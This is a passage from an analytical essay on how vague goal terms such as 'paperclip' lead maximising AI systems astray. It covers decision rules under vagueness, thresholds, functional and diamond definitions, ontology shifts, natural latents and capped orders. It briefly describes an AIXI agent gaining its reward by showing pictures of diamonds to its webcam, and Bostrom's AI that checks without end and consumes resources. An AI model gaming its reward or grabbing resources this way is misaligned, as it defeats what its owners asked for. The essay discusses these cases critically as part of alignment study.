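According to Williams, someone who always refuses such offers, however large the prize, treats borderline survival as death, and someone who always accepts treats it as survival. Accepting only when the prize is large enough makes sense, he thinks, if vagueness is a form of ignorance or if survival comes in degrees. If we reject both views, he concludes, Alpha should be inconstant, sometimes investing and sometimes refusing in the same circumstances. He offers ruling out the alternatives as a reason to explore this view, not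 as a proof of it.

His theory has two rules. Under Caprice, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson, an act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Under Randomize, the agent picks at random, and the chance of each act equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best. For the tonne of steel, each of the three plans is best on one sharpening, so each is permissible and has a one-in-three chance of being picked.

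### No compromises

Caprice rules out hedging between thresholds. Suppose the machine makes 346 kilograms of the steel into one-gram clips, 311 kilograms into 0.1-gram clips and the remaining 343 kilograms into milligram clips. It then has about 34.6 per cent of the best possible count whichever threshold applies, a guarantee an owner might well like. But on every sharpening some undivided plan scores nearly three times as much, so the divided plan is never best and the machine may not choose it.

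Williams describes a patient who is neither determinately alive nor determinately dead. An expensive treatment is best if he is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead. If the doctors were merely uncertain whether he was alive, a cheap, mediocre treatment could be a sensible compromise. Williams accepts that, on this theory, they must instead choose either the expensive treatment or none.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, takes the opposite view of a simpler case. If one act makes it indeterminate whether a person gets 100 units of value or 10, and another definitely gives 80, he thinks the person ought to take the 80. That seems the better judgement, at least for an owner who cares about having some paperclips on any reasonable understanding of the word. Williams's theory can't support Elson's claim because it permits either act.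 Taking the 80 is best on the sharpening where the other act gives 10, and the other act is best on the sharpening where it gives 100.

The theory also distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. Suppose Alpha could let a coin decide whether he invests or keeps the money, and would gain one extra unit by doing so. The toss would be worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he is not. On each sharpening, one of the two direct choices is worth more than the toss, so he is not permitted to toss the coin, even though choosing at random would give him the same chances of investing and keeping the money. Williams finds this result intriguing and puzzling. A computer program makes a random choice by calling a random-number generator, so the difference must lie in what the program does afterwards.

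### Money pumps and binding choices

A machine that may choose any option that is best on some sharpening can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off on every sharpening. Suppose it owns 1,000,000 one-gram clips, and a dealer offers a billion milligram clips for them. The machine may accept, because the trade is an improvement on the most lenient sharpening. The dealer then offers 999,000 one-gram clips for the billion. The machine may accept again, because milligram clips do not count on the other two sharpenings. It now has 1,000 fewer one-gram clips than it started with. If it lost the same 0.1% in every round, it would have about 368,000 left after a thousand rounds.

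If Alpha invests and the broker then offers half his money back to cancel the deal, Caprice permits him to accept, because cancelling is best if he is not Omega. But he then ends up with 5 units if he is Omega and −95 if he is not, whereas refusing the original offer would have given him 10 or −90. Philosophers call a series of choices like this, which leaves him 5 units worse off either way, a money pump. If Alpha chose independently at random each time, he would invest and then cancel in a quarter of cases.

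In a 2010 paper, Adam Elga used a puzzle of this kind to argue that subjective probabilities should be sharp, rather than too imprecise to express as a single number. The equivalent advice to the programmer would be to give the machine one exact threshold or one exact set of weights.

One way to resist is to judge whole sequences of choices. Weatherson's full version of Caprice permits a series only if the whole series is best on some sharpening, and trading the clips away and back at a loss is best on none. Williams objects that people cannot choose a complete plan for every offer they might receive. He prefers that the agent keep a list of sharpenings and, after each act, cross off those on which the act was not best. If Alpha invests, he crosses off the sharpening on which he is not Omega, and so refuses to cancel. After accepting the milligram clips, the machine crosses off the two stricter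 thresholds, and so refuses to trade back.

Elga objected that, in a similar proposal, the agent changes its beliefs without learning anything. Williams answers that the list may be only a record that guides the agent's actions without changing its beliefs. He is also attracted to a bolder answer, that the agent makes up its mind and forms a new belief it knows is arbitrary.

Elga then raised another difficulty. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars, worth one unit, to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting is plainly a good idea, since he can still do whatever he would have done and be a little richer. But if he expects to choose at random later, waiting is worth 56 on one sharpening and −94 on the other, as the coin toss was. Acting immediately could get him 100 on the first sharpening or −90 on the second, so waiting seems to be impermissible under the theory.

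Williams thinks two repairs are workable. The agent could rank complete plans on each sharpening and commit itself to one only gradually. The best plans on every sharpening begin with waiting. The drawback is that the agent's present beliefs and desires no longer fully explain its choice. Alternatively, on each sharpening Alpha could assume that he will later do whatever is rational on that sharpening. He would then be certain on one sharpening that he will invest and certain on the other that he will refuse, although he knows that the chance of each is one half.

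A machine may have less trouble with this than a person. It could draw one threshold at random at startup, store it and use it in every later decision. This protects it from the dealer and gives it the right answer about waiting, but it then behaves like a maximiser with a single sharp threshold. It has a one in three chance of making a billion one-milligram clips, and nothing in Williams's theory makes that a mistake.

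### Incommensurability as vagueness

Options that nobody can rank also occur in ordinary life, usually because values conflict. Someone donating a box of goods may have to choose between an arts charity and a charity for homeless people. She can perhaps judge how much good the gift would do in each field, but she has no agreed way to compare art with shelter. Philosophers call such cases incommensurable, and John Broome proposed in the 1990s that they are cases of vagueness.

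Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, defends this view with a simple model. The overall value of a gift is

A × x + (1 − A) × y

where x is its value for the arts, y its value for relieving homelessness and A the weight on the arts. Suppose the gift to the arts charity would be worth 60 units on the first scale and the gift to the homeless charity 40 on the second. The arts gift is better if A is above 0.4. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is admissible, it is indeterminate which gift is better.

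This explains why a small bonus often fails to settle a hard choice. If a sponsor adds 0.5 per cent to the arts gift, that gift becomes better for any A above about 0.399, but some admissible weights are still below that. If the two gifts had been exactly equal in value, any bonus would have made one better. The same applies to the plans for the tonne. An extra kilogram of steel for a machine that makes 0.1-gram clips doesn't make its output determinately better than one-gram clips, because 0.1-gram clips still score zero on the strictest sharpening.

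Ruth Chang, a leading opponent of the reduction, holds that some options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that a hard choice leaves a question open. After giving to the arts charity, the donor can still wonder whether she did the right thing, and someone who chose differently really disagrees with her. Arbitrarily deciding whether a vague word applies seems to leave no such question.

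Williams answers with another offer to Alpha, who can take a holiday now if Omega later does hard labour to pay for it. This is a fair bargain if Alpha is Omega, but if he isn't, he is forcing someone else to work for his holiday. It is vague whether he is Omega, yet Alpha could reasonably feel uneasy whatever he chose. Williams adds that stock examples such as "red" and "bald" hide this unease because so little is at stake. His reply is convincing about the unease, but it also makes it harder to call the choice merely arbitrary.

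Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes a weakness in Chang's positive argument for a fourth relation. Chang argues that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, because Mozart is more creative. A slight improvement in a painter should not make him incomparable with Mozart, so a series of slight improvements from Talentlessi to Michelangelo must leave Michelangelo comparable with Mozart too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang concludes that they are on a par. Elson objects that this is a heap argument about the word "comparable". Asgeirsson isn't sure that it is a genuine heap argument but agrees that it fails for the same reason, because the support for each step runs out partway through the series.

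### AI objectives that leave options unranked

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict sense. He starts from results in population ethics showing that several attractive principles together rank possible populations in a circle, so no objective function can satisfy them all. He suggests using objectives that leave some comparisons undecided or assign probabilities to different rankings.

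He also proves that leaving only one comparison undecided is never enough. Suppose the principles say that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. A system that accepts the first two judgements cannot leave A and C unranked, because those judgements together imply that C is better than A. At least two of the three comparisons must therefore stay undecided, and the same minimum of two applies to a circle of any length.

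The harder problem is what a system should do with options it can't rank. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good and doing research to break the tie. He considers none of them ideal, and the tonne of steel shows why some are worse than others:

- Doing nothing leaves the machine with no paperclips, which is worse than a million one-gram clips on every sharpening.
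- If it treats unranked plans as equal, then 1,000,000 one-gram clips equal a billion milligram clips, and so do 999,000 one-gram clips. The two stocks of one-gram clips would then have to equal each other, which they plainly don't.
- Searching further helps when some plan is best on every sharpening, as the five-gram clips were in the earlier example about lifetimes. For a bare count no such plan exists.

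Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, are more sceptical of formal answers. They match three accounts of vagueness to three ways of dealing with unclear standards for AI systems. They link epistemicism to systems that learn people's preferences from behaviour. They link respect for plural values, and the right to refuse a system altogether, to the view that the world itself sets limits to comparison. They link work on fairness, which adjusts systems until their outcomes are equitable, to the view that communities fix the meanings of their words.

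They think each approach deals with only part of the problem. They apply Chang's idea of parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. Developers should notice where a design depends on a hard choice, and let the people affected discuss it and object to it, both during design and after release.

This is sensible advice about words such as "safe", whose boundaries matter to many people. However, Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" very broadly, to include plain disagreement about values. Their link between epistemicism and preference learning is also loose. They say that on the epistemicist view more information may help reveal the boundary, but Williamson holds that nobody can know where it lies. A machine could watch people use paperclips for years without finding a hidden threshold, though public discussion could still produce one that people accept.

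### One microgram at a time

The machine may also reach its clip size gradually. Suppose it has a million one-gram clips and considers taking one microgram from each. The metal it saves is enough for one more clip, and nobody could see the difference in the rest. It can then repeat the change, gaining at least one clip each time, and if it always does so, it ends with 10^12 specks.

Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer is a human version of this problem. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and each week she may turn the dial up by one, but never down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and every turn earns her $10,000, so it seems she should always turn the dial. Yet at setting 1,000 she is in such pain that she would gladly return all ten million dollars to go back to zero.

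Quinn concluded that the self-torturer's preferences are circular and that maximising at each moment is a bad strategy for her. She should pick a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if one more turn of the dial later seems better. For the machine, this would mean fixing a clip size before it starts.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) argued that the self-torturer needs no fixed stopping point. They described her aims of making enough money and living a relatively pain-free life as vague projects, which a person carries out over a long period and can judge only over the whole of that period. Such a project requires her to stop somewhere, but permits her to stop at any of a range of settings, even when one more turn would better serve her preferences at that moment. An owner's wish for a good supply of decent paperclips might be a project of this kind, but a machine that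 maximises at every step could not use this permission to stop.

Elson replies that maximising is not the problem. He first considers a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, and also wants to watch television. Suppose a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units. Each stone takes half an hour, which means giving up 4 units' worth of television, and ten hours remain before nightfall. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then work until dark, for a total of 140 units. At almost every moment he can wait a little longer and still finish the cairn, but at one moment he cannot. If "cairn" is vague, nobody can say which moment that is, but it is still false that he can always wait a little longer.

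Elson treats the self-torturer in the same way. If her values were exact, the benefit of the money minus the harm of the pain would rise to a peak and then fall, and she should stop at the peak. If her values are vague, there is instead a range of settings where it is indeterminate whether stopping maximises. She should pick any setting in that range, because stopping outside it definitely fails to maximise.

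Asgeirsson doubts that this solves the original puzzle. In a heap argument, the only reason to accept a late step is that one has accepted the step before it. But in Quinn's story, one can check each turn separately, because the money is certain and the person feels no change. Elson can deny that a turn is worthwhile only by denying part of the story. Elson sets the imperceptible differences aside and grants that they are a problem for any view.

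The shaving machine falls on Elson's side of this distinction. The only argument that a two-milligram clip is still a paperclip is that a slightly heavier clip was one. So it is false that every shaving improves the result. If the threshold could be any whole number of micrograms between a milligram and a gram, then wherever it lies, exactly one shaving turns the whole stock into scrap. The machine's mistake is to accept each shaving because it is an improvement under nearly every sharpening.

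The machine's position is worse than the self-torturer's in one respect. Once she has gone too far, each further turn hurts her more, which gives her a reason to stop. But the machine's score on a given sharpening stays at zero once the clips are too light to count, so the machine loses nothing by going on.

Williams's running list would stop the machine at a random point. He applies it to someone who classifies a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange, with 99 borderline patches and so 100 possible boundaries. She calls the first borderline patch red with a chance of 99 in 100, the next with a chance of 98 in 99, and so on. She has a one in ten chance of calling the first 90 red. If she does, the chance that she will call the next one red is still 9 in 10, although it would have been only 9 in 100 if she had seen that patch first. The model captures the pressure to keep answering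 "red", but Williams admits that it doesn't fit the observation that people who finally switch to "not red" often take back their last few answers.

Elson's advice would keep the machine from making specks, since clips lighter than a milligram are definitely not the best use of the steel on any of the three sharpenings. It would leave open which weight to choose between a milligram and a gram. For the self-torturer, settings in the borderline zone may differ so little in value that it hardly matters which she picks. But a machine that counts clips would make a thousand times as many objects at a milligram each as at a gram each, and the owner may find only one of those sizes useful.

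## Fixes that redefine the target

Choosing among sharpenings leaves the word "paperclip" as vague as it was. The owner of the tonne can instead give the machine a different target, one that has fewer borderline cases or gives the machine no advantage in making them.

### A stipulated threshold

The simplest replacement for a vague predicate is a definition with a numerical threshold. The owner might define a paperclip, for this machine, as a steel clip weighing at least 0.5 grams. Anyone with a scale can then check the output, and the collector who couldn't tell whether he had a billion paperclips or none gets a definite answer.

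Laws often use thresholds like this. A parliament can set the age of adulthood at eighteen without much harm, although nothing special happens on that birthday, because people can't choose their age and only a few are close to the line at any time. A maximiser, however, chooses where its products fall, and it puts every one of them exactly on the line. The owner may have picked 0.5 grams for want of a better figure, but every clip he gets will weigh exactly that.

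The University of Leeds paper *Kind concepts as idealised models* argues that somebody always has to choose the edges of a concept, because data alone never settle them. For instance, biologists could have counted a dog's life from the egg and sperm instead of from the fertilised egg, and the facts would have been the same. If that is right, a threshold is not flawed merely because somebody chose it. The problem is that a great deal depends on the choice when a maximiser optimises for the target it defines.

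The owner can limit the damage by setting a strict threshold, because one that is slightly too low can make every clip worthless, while one twice as high as necessary only halves the count. At one gram, he gets a million clips that everybody recognises. But if he is a collector who would have been happy with clips of 0.2 grams, he gets only a fifth as many as he could have had. The rule also excludes some clear paperclips, so he is no longer asking for paperclips in general.

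A minimum mass also leaves the other boundaries of "paperclip" vague. An ordinary clip has three bends of about 180 degrees each, or 540 degrees in total. Suppose the machine has steel for two million half-gram clips but can bend wire through a total of only 540 million degrees before its deadline. It can finish one million proper clips, or it can bend two million wires half as far. If half-bent wires might count, the owner needs a second threshold, for bending. He will need another threshold for every feature that uses the machine's limited resources and that his rule omits, because maximising pushes such features to their lowest permitted values.

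### Adding up degrees

The owner might avoid drawing a line at all by giving partial credit. Suppose a clip of one gram or more is a paperclip to degree 1, and a lighter clip of mass m is a paperclip to degree (m/1 g)^k, where k is a positive number that sets how quickly the degree falls. If the machine adds up the degrees, a tonne made into clips of up to one gram is worth

V(m) = (M/m) × (m/1 g)^k

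The best clip is the one with the most worth per gram, so everything depends on k.

| Mass of each clip | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 g | 3,160,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 mg | 31,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 microgram | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With k below 1, the machine still has an incentive to make specks. The problem is worse than under a threshold, because the degree never reaches zero and so nothing stops the machine at a milligram. With k equal to 1, the total is the mass of the steel in grams, so the size of the clips makes no difference. With k above 1, the best clip weighs exactly one gram, so the machine makes no borderline cases.

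The owner wants this last result, and to get it he had to specify where full membership begins, but not where something stops being a paperclip. If he had put the point of full membership at 0.8 grams, the machine would have made 0.8-gram clips.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in k. A clip of 0.1 grams is a paperclip to degree 0.102 if k is 0.99 and to degree 0.098 if k is 1.01. A survey of English speakers probably couldn't tell these apart. Yet making microgram specks instead of one-gram clips raises the total score by about 15 per cent in the first case and lowers it by about 13 per cent in the second.

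Other curves give different answers. Suppose the degree rises along a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 at 0.3 grams to 1 at 0.7 grams, the range assumed earlier for the filed clip. (With x as the fraction of the way from 0.3 to 0.7, one such curve is 3x² − 2x³.) The best clip then weighs about 0.66 grams and is a paperclip to degree 0.97, so few owners would complain about it. Suppose instead that the degree falls by 1/3 with each tenfold reduction in mass, from 1 at one gram to 0 at one milligram. The sum is then the same as the expected count under logarithmic weights, so the best clip again weighs about 2.7 milligrams and is a paperclip only to degree 0.14.

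Adding up degrees first needs a justification. Ten men who are each bald to degree 0.1 don't amount to one bald man. If degrees only rank things as more or less of a paperclip, squaring every degree should change nothing, because the ranking stays the same. But squaring turns k = 0.5 into k = 1, and k = 1 into k = 2, so it changes which clips are best. The sum is meaningful only if a thing of degree 0.5 is worth exactly half a clear paperclip, and the ranking doesn't imply that.

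The usual logic of degrees doesn't justify adding them up either, because it makes "A or B" only as true as the truer of its two parts. If a warehouse holds a billion milligram clips, each a paperclip to degree about 0.03 (k = 0.5), then "There is at least one paperclip in the warehouse" is true to degree about 0.03, but the machine scores 31.6 million paperclips under the sum.

An owner could still choose k based on how useful the clips are to him. If a half-gram clip is a quarter as useful as a one-gram clip, then k is 2, and adding up the values makes sense because they now measure usefulness rather than how far a thing counts as a paperclip. He might then do better to include the use in the definition.

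### Defining a paperclip by its function

Suppose the owner defines a paperclip as a piece of bent steel wire that holds ten sheets of paper together. Specks and sawn lumps fail this test, but staples pass it. A staple weighs about 0.03 grams, so the machine's best plan is to make some thirty million staples. If the owner also wants to take the sheets apart without tearing them, he can add this missing part of the use to his definition. If the lightest wire that now passes weighs 0.25 grams, the machine makes four million clips of that weight.

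The maximiser still makes clips that barely qualify, but the boundary is now where clips stop being useful, so even these clips are worth having. This is the main advantage of a functional definition over an arbitrary threshold. Some vagueness remains in the test. A clip that just holds ten dry sheets on a laboratory bench may drop them in the post, and "holds" has its own borderline cases, such as a grip that slips after an hour. The owner can leave a margin by testing with twelve sheets and some shaking.

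This remedy is based on the idea that people sort things for a purpose, and that the purpose settles the unclear cases. In *Disguised Queries*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a factory worker who sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes. The factory wants bleggs for the vanadium that 98 per cent of them contain. The other 2 per cent contain palladium, as rubes do, but still glow in the dark like other bleggs. One of these belongs with the rubes if the worker is sorting by metal, and with the bleggs if the worker is sorting by glow. Once the worker knows both facts about the object, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is "really" a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that we have reason to care whether something is a blegg only when that question stands in for another one.

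People who ask whether a 0.2-gram clip is a paperclip may want to know different things. A clerk wants to know whether it will hold his papers, and a scrap dealer wants to know how much steel is in it. Each can answer his question without deciding whether the clip counts as a paperclip.

The collector is harder to help because he wants paperclips for their own sake. He isn't asking what counts as a paperclip in order to serve some other purpose, but he clearly cares about the answer. We can ask him what he likes about paperclips. If he likes the look of the loops, he has a purpose after all, and a clip too small to see doesn't serve it. If he can give no such reason, then as far as I can see, only a further decision about what to value can settle the boundary.

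People face similar decisions. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* treats the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person as a question about whether we should care a lot about chimpanzees, which are neither typical people nor typical non-people, rather than about how to define the word. We can know every relevant fact about their brains and abilities and still have to decide. A machine with "paperclip" as its final goal would face the same kind of question about milligram clips, except that a programmer will already have decided it, perhaps without noticing.

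### The diamond maximiser

The remaining way to redefine the target is to choose a goal with a sharper boundary. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an imagined agent, with practically unlimited computing power, whose goal is to create as much diamond as possible. A carbon atom counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. The purpose of the example was to show that giving an agent a goal is hard even when the goal is simple, and nobody proposed it as a fix for the vagueness of "paperclip".

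Counting carbon atoms that have four neighbours avoids the problem of minimal mass. Counting diamonds would bring back M/m, since nothing fixes how small a crystal can be and still count as a diamond. A tonne of carbon contains about 5 × 10^28 atoms, and no arrangement can score higher than that. In a single cube of diamond, 66 centimetres along each side, about one atom in a billion lies on the surface and lacks its four neighbours, compared with roughly one in ten in grains five nanometres across. The machine therefore scores higher by making large crystals, which are clear cases of diamond.

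Arbital's definition isn't perfect, because it counts the middle carbon atom in neopentane, a gas that nobody would call diamond. In each neopentane molecule, that atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms, each of which carries three hydrogen atoms. Only one carbon atom in five qualifies, so a tonne of carbon made into neopentane scores about 10^28, a fifth of what it scores as diamond, and the maximiser wouldn't exploit the flaw.

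A false positive is therefore harmless only if it scores less than the real thing per unit of whatever is scarce. If the machine has plenty of carbon but little energy, and diamond takes more than five times as much energy per carbon atom as neopentane, it will make neopentane. Hexagonal diamond, a rare form found in some meteorites, scores the same as ordinary diamond because all its interior atoms also have four carbon neighbours. The machine would presumably make whichever was easier.

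Arbital lets the reader choose the exact meaning of "bound", requiring only a crisp definition whose maximum we would still see as diamond. The word has borderline cases, because if you pull two carbon atoms apart a trillionth of a metre at a time, no single step obviously breaks the bond. This matters much less than the missing threshold for paperclips. In diamond, an atom's four nearest neighbours are 0.154 nanometres away and the next nearest are 0.252 nanometres away, so any cut-off between the two gives the same count. Stretching the bonds towards the cut-off doesn't raise the count, because each atom counts once however loosely it is bound.

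A machine that could build carbon nuclei out of other matter would again gain by making each one lighter. The same mass yields about 8 per cent more nuclei of carbon-12 than of carbon-13. The machine would stop at carbon-12, because the objective counts how long the nuclei last and half of any sample of carbon-11 decays within about twenty minutes. Physics therefore sets a minimum mass for each nucleus, which the word "paperclip" does not do for paperclips.

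None of this helps the collector, who wants paperclips rather than diamonds. If he counts steel atoms inside paperclips, the machine will again maximise the total mass of paperclips, regardless of their size.

### When the world model changes

Even the diamond goal is exact only within a world model that contains carbon atoms. Arbital calls the difficulty of tying a goal to a world model "ontology identification" (a model's ontology is the set of things that exist according to the model). Programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know where to find it in the model the agent has learned.

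The second difficulty is clearest in AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensor readings. Each explanation is a program that predicts the readings, and there is no general way to find the number of diamonds by inspecting an arbitrary program. The designers could reward AIXI for what its webcam shows, but then it could succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

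Suppose instead that the agent can consider only explanations in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. It can then easily measure the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. But real atoms have nuclei, and when the agent sees the results of experiments on them, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do.

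The common-sense fix is for the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, and to keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no candidate formula for it. The step can also make a sharp goal vague. An agent that knows only indivisible atoms can't ask whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Once it knows about neutrons, it finds atoms that form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but are heavier, and its old goal doesn't determine whether they count. Arbital's definition includes them by allowing "any number of neutrons", which nobody could have written before neutrons were discovered.

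A commenter on Arbital's page replied that the difficulty comes from the example, since hardly anyone would build an AI by writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it. A system that learns what "diamond" refers to from experience could revise that belief as its physics improves, just as people did. This seems right about the change from atoms to nuclei, where nearly every case in the old model has an obvious counterpart in the new one. It doesn't help with carbon-14, because nothing in the experience from which the system learned the word settles whether a diamond can be made of it.

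De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a goal across automatically. The agent has an old model with a utility for each state, and a new model that it now believes. A map φ gives each new state s a set of probabilities over the old states r, and the new utility is the average

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

To find φ, a program also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones, and adjusts the two together. If the maps are good, translating a state from either model into the other, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. The two models' predictions of what the agent sees should match too. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,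 and the program searches for the pair of maps that minimises it.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the corresponding old end, and each place next to an end with its old counterpart. It matched the new middle place about equally with the two old middle places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope.

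The middle place is a borderline case that the better model has created. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old third place, the new fourth place would be worth 1 and the middle place 0.496. This value works like a degree of membership that nobody had to choose, but it comes from how well the two models predict each other, which is no evidence of what the owner would accept. A maximiser would also exploit it like any other degree. If it could visit the middle place three times in the time one visit to the fourth place takes, it would choose the middle, scoring about 1.49 instead of 1.

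De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) addresses a related question about trained networks.

That paper treats each layer of a network as holding a small machine that takes inputs, changes state and gives outputs. It looks for the smallest such machine that captures the dynamics. If different networks share that machine, a goal defined in terms of it might carry over from one network to another.

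### Whether nature supplies the boundary

The hope behind such work is that some concepts are natural, so that very different minds will arrive at them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this must happen for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy mediation, which means that once its value is known, neither part carries further information about the other. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that she can work out its value from either part alone. The temperature of a gas nearly satisfies both conditions, since any moderately large portion reveals it, and distant portions have little else in common.

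Alice can be sure of expressing her variable in terms of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Half of the proof is short. Bob could use a complete description of the first part as his variable, since it trivially accounts for the connection between the two parts. So Alice must be able to work out her variable from the first part alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second part alone.

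If "paperclip" were a natural latent, an owner and a machine could be confident of meaning the same thing by it. But Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. One of their examples shows where the approximation fails. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first result is only 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is close to one half.

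The average error is small because few coins are near the boundary. If a machine were rewarded for every coin that favours heads, and bending coins took effort, it would bend each one just enough to qualify. Its coins would all be in the narrow range where two batches of flips often disagree.

Paperclips are similar. Nearly all office paperclips weigh about a gram, and hardly anything clip-shaped weighs a few milligrams. A minimum weight of 0.5 grams would therefore sort existing objects almost the same way as a minimum of 2 milligrams, so the data give a learner little reason to prefer either. But with the same amount of steel, a maximiser makes two million clips under the first minimum and 500 million under the second.

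John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, says that the conditions for natural latents can pick out particular clusterings, but he lists many open questions, including how to represent the information. A cluster needn't have a sharp edge. The psychologist Hampton says that people agree on the centre of an everyday category, while its boundary may be vague and disputed. Yudkowsky, in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, says that a definition such as "feathered flying things" only has to lead the listener to the cluster of birds, so it can work even though penguins don't fly. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that separate groups of people form similar concepts, but warns against assuming that concepts simply exist in the world with fixed boundaries.

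"Paperclip" may not be a natural abstraction. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay that collects examples for testing this theory, doubts that "chair" is one, because what rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have in common is that one person can sit on them. Dogs share more with each other than a use, and so do gases. Paperclips seem more like chairs in this respect, so the owner would have to go back to defining them by their function.

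Natural latents are also specific to an environment. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that when the environment changes, an agent needs a new model with new latents. A maximiser that turns a tonne of steel into milligram clips changes the environment. Its clips form their own cluster, and the statistics don't determine whether this is a new kind of paperclip or a new kind of grit.

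Nature supplies a usable boundary only where there is a gap that no optimiser can fill. Carbon has six protons and nitrogen has seven, and no machine can make an atom with six and a half. But an optimiser could fill the gap between an ordinary paperclip and a speck of steel. That gap exists only because nobody has had a reason to make the things in between.

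## Fixes that restrain or redirect the optimiser

An owner who can't find a sharper target than "paperclips" can still change how the machine pursues it. He can order a limited number, keep the machine to familiar designs, or make it optimise less aggressively. He can also have it treat his instruction as evidence of what he wants, and ask him when that evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Ordering a limited number

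Suppose the owner orders a thousand clips instead of as many as possible. The objective becomes

U = min(N, 1,000)

where N is the number of paperclips. A thousand one-gram clips use only a kilogram of the tonne, so the machine gains nothing by making them smaller. They also count under all three thresholds from the earlier examples (1 gram, 0.1 grams and 1 milligram). If the machine gives the thresholds equal weight, one-gram clips have an expected score of 1,000, compared with 667 for 0.1-gram clips and 333 for milligram clips. Without the cap, the same rule chose milligram clips.

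The cap has to suit the supply of metal. If the owner orders ten million clips, the expected score is 1 million for one-gram clips, 6.7 million for 0.1-gram clips and 3.3 million for milligram clips, so the machine makes 0.1-gram clips, which the strictest sharpening excludes. If the machine instead has a single lenient threshold and accepts anything from a milligram upwards, a thousand milligram clips score the same as a thousand one-gram clips, and even a slight reason to save steel will lead it to make the smaller ones.

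In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubts that giving an AI a limited goal would limit what it does. He imagines an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It might have false memories of making them, so it can never be certain that it has succeeded, and further checking always has a higher expected value than stopping. In his 2012 version, quoted in the LessWrong post *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, the AI is told to make only 32 paperclips and still keeps testing endlessly.

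Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent and each check halves it. The tenth check raises the chance of success by only about one in 100,000, but if checking carries no penalty, the machine still gains by doing it. A commenter on the post suggests penalising the machine for the resources it uses. If the penalty for each check is a billionth of the value of success, the machine stops after 23 checks. A deadline also helps. If the clips are due by midnight, the machine can't correct a shortfall after that. The post's solution is to have the program stop once its confidence reaches a set level, such as 99.9 per cent, without also requiring it to be sure that its confidence is that high.

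These answers work when the doubt concerns a fact. Suppose the machine has made a million milligram clips. Its confidence that it has filled the order is

(chance that it has made a million such objects) × (weight on the thresholds they meet)

Checking brings the first factor close to 1, but the second stays at one third however often the machine counts or photographs the clips, because no fact about them is missing. A machine told to stop at 99.9 per cent confidence would therefore never stop. If it treated the second factor as missing information, it might spend the rest of its resources researching English usage. It could fill the order at once by making heavier clips, if it had enough steel.

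An order for "at least" a million clips could also go wrong with the satisficing agents Bostrom has suggested, which accept any plan that is good enough. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the first such plan a clever system considers may be an extreme one. If a plan needs only a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, making as many as physically possible would qualify. For the tonne, that could again mean a billion milligram clips.

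### Keeping to clear examples

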